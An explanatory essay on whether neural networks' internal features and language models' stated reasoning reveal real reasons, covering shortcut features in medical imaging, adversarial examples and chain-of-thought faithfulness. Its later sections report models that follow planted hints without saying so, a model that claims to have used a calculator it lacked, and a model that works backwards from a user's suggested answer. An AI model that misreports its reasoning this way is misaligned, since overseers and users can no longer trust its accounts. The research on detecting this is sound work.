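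When a neuron feeds the output directly, multiplying its activations by its weight to the output before computing the strength fixes both problems. If the weight is zero, the weighted activations are all zero, and so is the strength. Doubling the activations and halving the weight no longer changes the strength. If the weight is −1, the strength for "cylinder" is −0.69, which is right because the neuron's activity then counts against "cylinder" in the network, even though the neuron is more active for cylinders.

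The repair doesn't extend easily to earlier layers, where a neuron's effect depends on what other neurons are doing. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave open whether someone can use the weights to build a readable "network of reasons". Goel and colleagues have begun work on a similar problem. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 groups of three to five features that looked alike and asked it to guess which one would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the later features each one connects to, but that is still far from 0.

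### Who chooses the propositions

The researcher, not the network, supplies the proposition "the echo came from the cylinder" when she decides which situations to include and how to group them. With 1,024 situations there are 2^1,024 possible groupings, and the formula gives a strength for all but two of them. Most of these groupings don't correspond to anything people would call a consideration.

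Descriptions that apply to the same situations also count as the same proposition. In the sonar data, "metal cylinder", "mine" and "this particular cylinder" all apply to the same 111 echoes, so a neuron speaks for all three with the same strength. If slow decay occurred in exactly those echoes, the neuron would speak for "slow decay" just as strongly, and the method could not distinguish the reason from the conclusion.

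More varied situations would help. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention that a situation could include who wrote a digit, or which digit the writer meant. If the data included echoes from several cylinders, the strengths for "metal cylinder" and "this particular cylinder" would differ. But someone still has to think of the distinction and collect the data.

The choice of situations also matters because the formula raises e to the power of each activation, so a single extreme case can outweigh all the others. If one rock echo in the example had given the neuron an activation of 5 instead of 0, its strength for "cylinder" would have been −1.35 instead of 0.81. Hornischer and Leitgeb got similar patterns from training images and new ones, which is reassuring, but they also ask what theoretical guarantees are possible. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*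 (2025) provides one for other methods of matching neurons to concepts, limiting how far a match measured on a sample can exceed the true match. A similar guarantee for the strengths would make them more dependable, though it would not show that the network uses the neuron.

Newer tools let a researcher start without a list of propositions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain their own internal activity in plain language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second model to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They judged a description by how accurately the second model could rebuild the activation.

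In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. The experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the change back into activity and added it to the model. About half the time, the model switched to a new rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house".

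These descriptions come closer to Chalmers's thought log than the reasons method does, because nobody has to choose the propositions in advance. They are also less dependable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right but sometimes contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. They also don't give strengths or links from one belief to another, so they are not a reason log. A researcher could take a proposition from a description and compute how strongly various neurons speak for it, if she could tell in which situations it was true.

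### Neurons, pixels and thermometers

A thermometer that showed 2 and 1 on two warm days and 0 on two cold ones would have the same vector as the neuron in the example, so by the formula it would speak for "it is warm" with strength 0.81. Hornischer and Leitgeb also compute vectors for the digit network's input layer, whose "neurons" are only pixel brightness values.

This would not trouble Chalmers, who is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, in a generalised sense that does not require a mind. He thinks such generalised attitudes can help explain what AI systems do. But if even a thermostat represents something in this sense, the claim that a neuron does is much less interesting.

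Leitgeb's theory suggests a better reply, because it is about normative reasons. A thermometer reading is a reason to think that it is warm, for anyone who can read the thermometer. In the same way, a neuron's activity can be a reason for a researcher to think that an image shows a 3. This is the evidence reading, and the thermometer example does not count against it.

Hornischer and Leitgeb also describe having a reason as an attitude that an agent needs in order to believe something. It is hard to find such an agent in the calculation, because the researcher chooses the prior probabilities and the network never carries out the update. The digit network does perform a similar calculation at its output, but it spreads probability over ten possible answers for one image, while the method spreads it over 1,024 images for one neuron.

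The strength is also the same for every input. When the network in the example receives the first rock echo, the neuron's activation is zero, yet its strength for "cylinder" is still 0.81. A defender could compare this with the general claim that black clouds are a reason to expect rain, which is true even on a clear day. But an operator who asks why the network answered "cylinder" wants to know what counted in favour of that answer for that particular echo.

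The formula is a poor test of whether a network responds to a feature as evidence, because adding a constant to every activation leaves every strength unchanged. The addition multiplies every e^r(w) by the same factor, which cancels. Such a shift does cause a difficulty for another reading of the vectors that Hornischer and Leitgeb suggest, in which a neuron represents the set of situations where its activation is positive. The neuron with activations 2, 1, 0 and 0 then represents "cylinder". Adding 1 throughout makes it represent a proposition that is always true, while subtracting 1.5 makes it represent only the first cylinder echo. The network's answers need not change, because the next layer's biases can absorb the shift. Hornischer and Leitgeb avoid this difficulty in their experiments by using strengths.

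But a measure that ignores constants can give a neuron zero strength even when the neuron determines the network's answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for slow decay and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "metal" whenever the neuron is active. On clean recordings, where only metal echoes decay slowly, the neuron speaks for "metal" with strength 0.5. A faulty recorder then makes every echo decay slowly. The activation is now 1 for every echo, so the strength for "metal" on the faulty recordings is zero. Zero is correct as a measure of the evidence, but the network still answers "metal" every time.

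A second network has a neuron that detects the fault and stays at zero when the recorder is faulty. Its strengths are also 0.5 on the clean recordings and zero on the faulty ones, though this network is not fooled. The two neurons' strengths differ only if the researcher pools the recordings. With one metal echo and one rock echo from each kind of recording, the first neuron's strength is 0.19 and the second's is 0.31, because the second neuron's activity is better evidence of metal. She still has to look at the networks' answers to find out which one stops relying on slow decay when the recorder is faulty.

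## Predictive features that people do not recognise or would reject

Sonar operators recognise slow decay and accept it as a sign of metal. A network may instead depend on a feature that people would reject once they heard about it, or on one for which they have no concept. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) found examples of each in networks that classify medical images.

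Researchers trained a classifier and then a second network that could realistically redraw the classifier's input images. They used the second network to increase or decrease one visual attribute of an image and observed how the classifier's prediction changed. They selected the attributes that most often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 and showed the redrawn images to a panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers.

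Pale spokes in the lens, a sign that eye doctors also look for, made one network more confident that a photographed eye had a cataract. Thicker eyeliner made another network more confident that the patient's blood was low in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. A panel of experts concluded that the network had probably picked up an association between eyeliner and low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age. A paler eyelid margin made a network more confident that the patient's blood sugar was poorly controlled. The panel knew of no such sign, but guessed that it might come from a disease of the eyelid glands that often accompanies diabetes. For some other attributes, the experts could see that the image was changing but could not describe how.

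### Shortcuts that are good evidence

Eyeliner is a shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is about. Lang and colleagues found another in chest X-rays, where a darker image made the network more likely to answer "abnormal". The likely explanation is that hospital staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists further cases, including networks that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, and hip-fracture data in which the identity of the scanner predicted the labels perfectly. (A popular story about a network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs, but learned the weather instead, has no known source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened.)

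A shortcut can be good evidence. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 5 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women have low haemoglobin. Suppose also that 600 of the women and none of the men wear eyeliner, and that eyeliner is unrelated to haemoglobin among the women. Then 20 percent of the patients who wear eyeliner have low haemoglobin, compared with 12.5 percent of all patients. On the evidence reading, a feature only has to be good evidence for the output to count as a reason, so eyeliner is a weak reason to expect low haemoglobin in this clinic.

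Doctors would still reject eyeliner as a reason, because they already know which patients are women and the eyeliner tells them nothing more. The chest drain is a more extreme case, because it is nearly conclusive evidence of a collapsed lung, but whoever put it in had already made the diagnosis. A network that relies on drains will do well on a hospital's old X-rays but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, which are the cases the hospital wanted it to find.

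Shortcuts are still easy to find in recent networks and hard to rule out. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget and colleagues (2025) covered up parts of medical images and found that networks could rely on parts irrelevant to the diagnosis. The accuracy figures revealed this for chest X-rays but showed no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, an eye disease. The researchers warn that a network may look at the correct region and still use the wrong feature in it.

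*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) describes networks that relied on differences between two individual imaging devices. Using a single device may not prevent the problem. If a clinic scans its healthy volunteers in spring and its patients in autumn, and the sensor degrades in between, sensor wear will predict the disease.

Shortcuts can cause a network to miss disease more often in one group than in another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, measured such gaps in a chest X-ray model across 48 findings. The rate of missed cases differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between the youngest adults and people over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. These gaps are too widespread to blame on a few odd labels, but they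 don't show how many of the findings involve a shortcut, since a disease can also look different in an older body.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, a change too faint for people to see made a network switch its label for a picture of a panda from "panda" to "gibbon", with 99.3 percent confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many such errors come from features that do predict the label. Researchers had at first taken these errors for flaws in the networks, perhaps caused by learning accidental noise in the training set.

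They define a feature f as any function that assigns a number to an image, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is the average of

y f(x)

over all images x. Its robust usefulness is the average of

min y f(x + δ)

where δ is whichever small permitted change does the most damage. Suppose cats score +1 and dogs −1 both on ear shape and on some faint texture. Each feature then has a usefulness of 1. If a permitted change can shift the ear score by at most 0.1 but the texture score by 2, the robust usefulness is 0.9 for ear shape and −1 for texture. Texture is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards it just as much as ear shape.

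To find out whether real images contain such features, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each image, they took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat". They altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

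In a harsher version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". The features that people can see then consistently indicate the wrong class, and a network that learned them would classify an ordinary dog as a cat.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (%) | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
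| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 percent. The network had learned something true about dogs and cats from images that would look mislabelled to a person.

One objection is that the alterations might have slightly changed the features people can see, and that the network learned from those changes. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the accuracy in the harder version of the experiment, where the visible features are misleading. A more important limit comes from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. A network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images well. Some adversarial examples are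 therefore just errors, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

Later papers dispute the importance of non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether a network could learn a good general representation of images from these features alone. It concludes that they are far less useful to networks trained without labels, and so resemble shortcuts tied to one method of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to the way they pack many features into overlapping directions. If that is right, the vulnerability comes largely from how a network stores its features and less from the images.

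### Reading race from X-rays

Medical images contain a signal of patients' self-reported race that people had not suspected. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict race from these images, and on X-rays the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score for that group than it gives a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

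Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Yang and colleagues tested three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, on 480 chest X-rays. They identified the patient's sex fairly well but did barely better than guessing on race. On the same images, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. The probe was trained on the internal activity of a chest X-ray model that had not been trained to recognise race.

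People have a concept of race, but not of whatever in the image reveals it. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several candidates. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which carry information about bone density, left the score for Black patients at about 0.96. The networks also succeeded on heavily filtered images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the radiologists among the researchers could not tell that these images were X-rays. It also reports that networks shown only one ninth of each image told White patients from the rest with AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 for the three upper pieces and 0.60 for the bottom middle piece.

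Follow-up studies have found several partial explanations. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the shapes in each image and kept only the number of pixels of each shade of grey. A program could still predict race from these counts with an AUC of 0.77. Lang and colleagues found that more visible bones made a network more likely to predict "Black", while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones made it less likely. Their panel suspected that collarbone height reflected whether staff had taken the X-ray at the bedside, but the effect was the opposite of what they expected.

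In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system that compares large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. They conclude that networks separate racial groups by how staff took the images rather than by anatomy. On comparisons with a known answer, the system's first answer was right only 47 percent of the time, so their conclusion is worth investigating but not yet reliable.

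The networks also worked at hospitals they had not trained on. One trained on X-rays from Boston scored 0.97 for Black patients both at Stanford and at Emory in Atlanta. The habits of a single hospital therefore cannot explain the result, but a habit common to all three could. For example, if Black patients are more often in hospital beds when staff X-ray them, the signs of a bedside X-ray will carry some information about race everywhere. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category. Such a category can leave traces in an X-ray through the way people live and the way hospitals treat them, so the results do not suggest that the networks have discovered a biological property.

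A network that diagnoses disease might encode race without using it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks only to diagnose, froze them, and trained a probe on top to predict race. At an outside hospital, the probe reached an AUC of 0.623. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered this to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis (0.738, compared with 0.742 without cropping). At the home hospital, cropping made no real difference to either figure. The networks can evidently diagnose about as well with less racial information, but the experiment doesn't show whether they use any of it. If they do, they are relying on a shortcut that no doctor could detect by looking at the X-ray.

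### Artefact or real pattern

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the results of Ilyas and colleagues leave an important question open. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), he complains that the debate has recognised only signal and noise. Useful non-robust features are not noise, because noise does not help to predict anything new. But they might be artefacts rather than signal. The method of processing introduces artefacts, but they can still be predictive.

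A lens flare is an artefact, since the scene contained no streak of coloured discs, but a viewer can use it to work out where the light source is. Buckner's more technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, and wherever the signal jumps, the sum overshoots the true value by about 9 percent of the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but no lower. The overshoot marks the position of the jump very reliably, but reading the signal's height from it gives the wrong value.

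He also recalls that when he cycled through a certain forest in Germany on sunny days, the light flickering between the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer across his field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. These contrasts may determine which mate a bird chooses. A feature that looks like noise to people may therefore be as real as any other.

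Buckner connects this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Quine's answer was that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors make predictions. But evolution did not prepare people to predict how proteins fold, and Buckner suggests that networks may offer a different and sometimes better starting point for such predictions.

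He argues that researchers need a theory of how networks produce artefacts in order to tell them from real patterns, and he proposes three ways to begin. Researchers can classify the odd features and trace each type to the design choice that causes it, as they did with the checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. They can check whether very different methods find the same feature. They can also test whether acting on the feature gives them any control over what it predicts.

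The comparison of methods has produced mixed results. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others of a different design, which suggests that the networks share features. But these networks learned from labels in much the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. The 2023 paper reports that the features are much less useful when the training method changes.

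Whether changing a feature would change the thing it predicts is a doubtful test of whether the feature is evidence. Treating the aura would not alter the forest, but tapping a barometer does not alter the weather either, and a falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm. Buckner allows that requiring control might be too strict, and that whether something is an artefact depends partly on the purpose. For example, the hundreds of lens flares in J. J. Abrams's *Star Trek* film were part of the picture because the director wanted them there.

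### Whether a reason has to be intelligible

If a network's answer depends on a pattern that predicts a disease well but that nobody can describe, someone who thinks the pattern is a reason to expect the disease can point out that a normative reason can exist without anyone noticing it. The difference that chicken-sexers look for existed before anyone discovered it, and it would be odd to say that it became evidence of a chick's sex only then. Likewise, if a pale eyelid margin does indicate poorly controlled blood sugar, it did so before Lang and colleagues found the connection.

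On the view that reasons must be intelligible, a feature becomes a reason only when someone can see how it bears on the conclusion. One argument for this view is that people combine a reason with others and drop it when something undercuts it. A doctor can do this with eyeliner because she understands why it is associated with low haemoglobin, but she could not do it with a pattern that nobody can identify. Goodman's riddle provides a more general argument. Countless features as strange as "grue" fit any set of past cases, so predicting those cases is not enough to make a feature evidence.

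Both views can be tested when the data shift, meaning that the network is given cases that differ from those it learned from. If the haemoglobin network were used in a clinic that treats only women, then, with the same made-up figures, 20 percent of patients would have low haemoglobin whether or not they wore eyeliner. Eyeliner would no longer be evidence about haemoglobin, and a doctor who knows why it worked in the mixed clinic could predict this without examining any patients.

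Nobody could have made such a prediction for the racial signal in X-rays. Researchers had to test it at other hospitals to learn that it still worked there. The same approach gave the opposite result for ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks that predicted age and sex kept their accuracy at other institutions, but those that predicted race were less accurate to begin with and did not transfer well. They seemed to predict race from other traits that happened to differ between the racial groups.

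These results support the view that a reason only has to track the truth. Researchers found that one obscure signal remained reliable elsewhere and another did not, without needing to describe either. The grue example is compatible with this view, because if emeralds stay green after the date, "grue" fails as a guide to them regardless of what anyone understands about them. Understanding a connection helps us find out in advance whether it will hold, but does not make it hold.

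But a feature can be evidence in one range of cases and not in another, so the tracking has to extend to the cases in question. The faint texture that separates cats from dogs is evidence in photographs that nobody has tampered with. Once an adversary can alter the photographs, the texture is worthless or misleading, just as a signature stops being good evidence once someone has a motive to forge it. Calling an unrecognised feature a reason is therefore incomplete without saying in which cases it holds, which anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know.

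Like the operator who relies on the sonar network, a doctor who accepts the network's answer can cite its record as her reason, but not the obscure feature. That record covers only the patients in the test. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, one of the researchers, Haoran Zhang, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough, which reduces the initial difference between the training data and the hospital's patients. But if the hospital later buys a new X-ray machine and the network depends on a feature nobody can describe, the staff will have to compare its answers with fresh diagnoses to learn whether the feature still predicts the diagnosis.

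## Whether the reasons a model states are the ones that moved it

When a language model reports a possible collapsed lung, a doctor can ask it why, which she cannot do with an X-ray classifier. The reasons it gives may be faithful, meaning that they name what produced the answer, or they may be a plausible account that the model would have given whatever had produced it. Many researchers assume that they are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used models' written reasoning and estimated that 244 of them also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

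### People who misreport what influenced them

People also give reasons on request, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that these reasons are often wrong. In their best-known study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

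In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

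Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain what influenced them by judging which influences are plausible, not by observing the influences themselves. Their explanations are right when the real influence happens to be noticeable and plausible. The best support for this comes from a study in which 152 students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. The experimenters cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than those predictions.

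These studies cannot show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admitted this, and added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They found the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with smells. Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that people did have some access to them. Other psychologists defended people's reports from thinking aloud as they work, which leave less room for guessing afterwards.

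*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual reading of the stocking study confuses the process of deciding with its psychological causes. People may be able to introspect on how they decided without being able to detect what caused the process to go as it did. This seems a fair point about the stockings, since the last pair a shopper handled may simply have looked better to her. If so, its apparent quality was her motivating reason, and its position explains why it looked better. Her only mistake would then be denying that position had anything to do with her choice, because she correctly reported the consideration that moved her.

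The study also can't show which shoppers the position influenced. Some would have picked the pair on the right anyway, and an experimenter can't have the same shopper choose again with no memory of the first choice, though this is possible with a language model.

### Planting an answer in the question

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues ran a test similar to the stocking study on language models. In one version, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, they put example questions in the prompt and made the first option the correct answer to every one. The models then tended to choose the first option for new questions, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. In a sense the models had better grounds for their choices than the shoppers, since a run of first options is some evidence that the next answer is also the first option.

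Later studies used reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked each question twice, once with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

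Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested, and two methods of judging gave these rates of acknowledgement:

| Content of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Keywords, then a panel of three models (%) |
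|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All hints | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The results of the two methods differ most for the professor. The keyword search counted any mention of him, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on what he believed. A model that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds can therefore pass the keyword search and still fail the judge's test.

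The rates also ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, far above the earlier 39 percent. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, but the count does not establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of what the reasoning contained.

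*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 rerun of the test on 30 models, found that all of them still followed such hints, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, though less often when the hint was wrong. It concluded that Anthropic was mistaken when it reported in 2025 that its newer models hardly used the hints any more, which would have made the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, but their developer shows only a summary of their reasoning, which could leave out a mention of the hint.

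All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the way the test works. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 24 of them, or 60 percent. If it would have switched on 10 of the 40 without any hint, the hint caused only 30 switches, and the true figure is 80 percent. Chen and colleagues corrected for switches that would have happened anyway by assuming they spread evenly over the options. But a model that reconsiders a question is more likely to land on the right answer, so the correction is too small when the hint is right. Dropping every question that a model sometimes solved without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. The rest may arise because a model given the right answer can often find a sound argument for it, and then has less need to mention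 the hint.

The rerun's results also depended heavily on which model was the judge. Claude 3 Opus found far less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts from DeepSeek-R1. In one of them, R1 reached option B by working through a rule of contract law, and also wrote that the question's metadata gave B. Claude 3 Opus decided that the reasoning depended on the metadata, but Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed. Comparisons between hints or models under one judge are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

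### Reasoning that a hint nudges and reasoning that runs backwards

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Any explanation leaves out most of the causes, and leaving one out doesn't make it false. For example, a sonar operator can truthfully say she relied on a sound's slow decay without mentioning the training that taught her to listen for it.

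*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hint could work in such cases. As a model writes, it repeatedly chooses one consideration from several, and the hint can bias each choice while every step remains plausible. The considerations it writes down may then really lead it to the answer, but the hint explains why it chose those and not others, much as position may explain why one pair of stockings looked better.

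Some chains of thought also misstate how the model reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features behind individual answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and then suppressed some of those features to check what they did. To find the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as it wrote. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no trace of any calculation.

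In a third case, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8 (the true value is about 0.755). Its internal activity showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. When they suggested different answers in the square-root problem, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64.

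The model worked out the cosine from the answer, though its chain of thought presented the answer as following from the cosine. Nisbett and Wilson found the same reversal in people. They showed students an interview with a college teacher who was either warm or cold. Students who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and insisted that these had made them dislike him. But students who saw the warm version mostly found the same accent and looks attractive, so the irritation came from the dislike.

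### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mismatch in a task that the model can do. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Inside the model, one group of features estimates the sum at around 92. Another group uses only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

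When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two groups of features at work, with no sign of carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help, and that nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method.

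The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works through a simplified copy of the model, so it could have missed some carrying. But other work also suggests that language models don't add by the schoolbook method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other language models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as small networks seem to do in modular addition.

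Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it is not how the model got it. People often justify an answer when someone asks how they reached it. Someone who knows by heart that seven eights are 56 might explain it by adding up eights, although she didn't do that when she answered.

### When the written reasoning does the work

A chain of thought differs from an explanation given afterwards because everything a model has written becomes part of the input for its next word. The chain can therefore serve as working memory, like the rough work in long division. To find out whether it does, researchers alter the text partway through and let the model continue. If they insert a mistake and the final answer changes to match, the answer depended on that step.

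Such tests give different results for different tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that on easy problems, mistakes inserted into a model's written steps often don't change its answer, so the answer is largely independent of those steps. The mistakes affect the answer more often as problems approach the limit of what the model can do. On the same tasks, they affected Llama's answers more often than Gemma's, which suggests that the effect depends on how hard a problem is for the particular model. On easy questions, a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on its answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports as "performative" reasoning.

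*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* acknowledges that a decorative chain of thought can still be accurate. A person who has solved a puzzle in her head may write out exactly the steps she took, and if someone then adds a mistake to her notes, her answer won't change.

The strongest case for trusting written reasoning is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR. METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The clues in earlier studies were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, so METR added harder ones. In one, an email says to add 4 to the solution of a brainteaser about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, then add 4 to get the suggested answer, 15.

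METR examined 21,272 runs in which a model could not have used a clue without written reasoning. Only three had a chain of thought that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. A second model, given the problem and the solver's output but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs in which a model had used one and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the others.

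These results are impressive for anyone who wants to monitor a model, but showing the steps is a weaker requirement than stating the reason. METR gives the example of a model that uses a clue reading "7 + 8 * 2" but writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning counts as faithful by the relaxed standard behind the figure of three because it includes all the arithmetic, even though the model invented the source of the numbers. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

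### Whether models can report their own internal states

A model could hardly report what moved it without some access to its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by adding a known state to the model's activity. He recorded the activity produced by text in capital letters, subtracted the activity for an ordinary text, and added the difference while Claude Opus 4.1 was answering whether it noticed an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

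Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report directly, so a model that infers what is wrong from its own odd output does not qualify. The model must also represent the state *as* a state of its own, and not just be more likely to say the associated word. His experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

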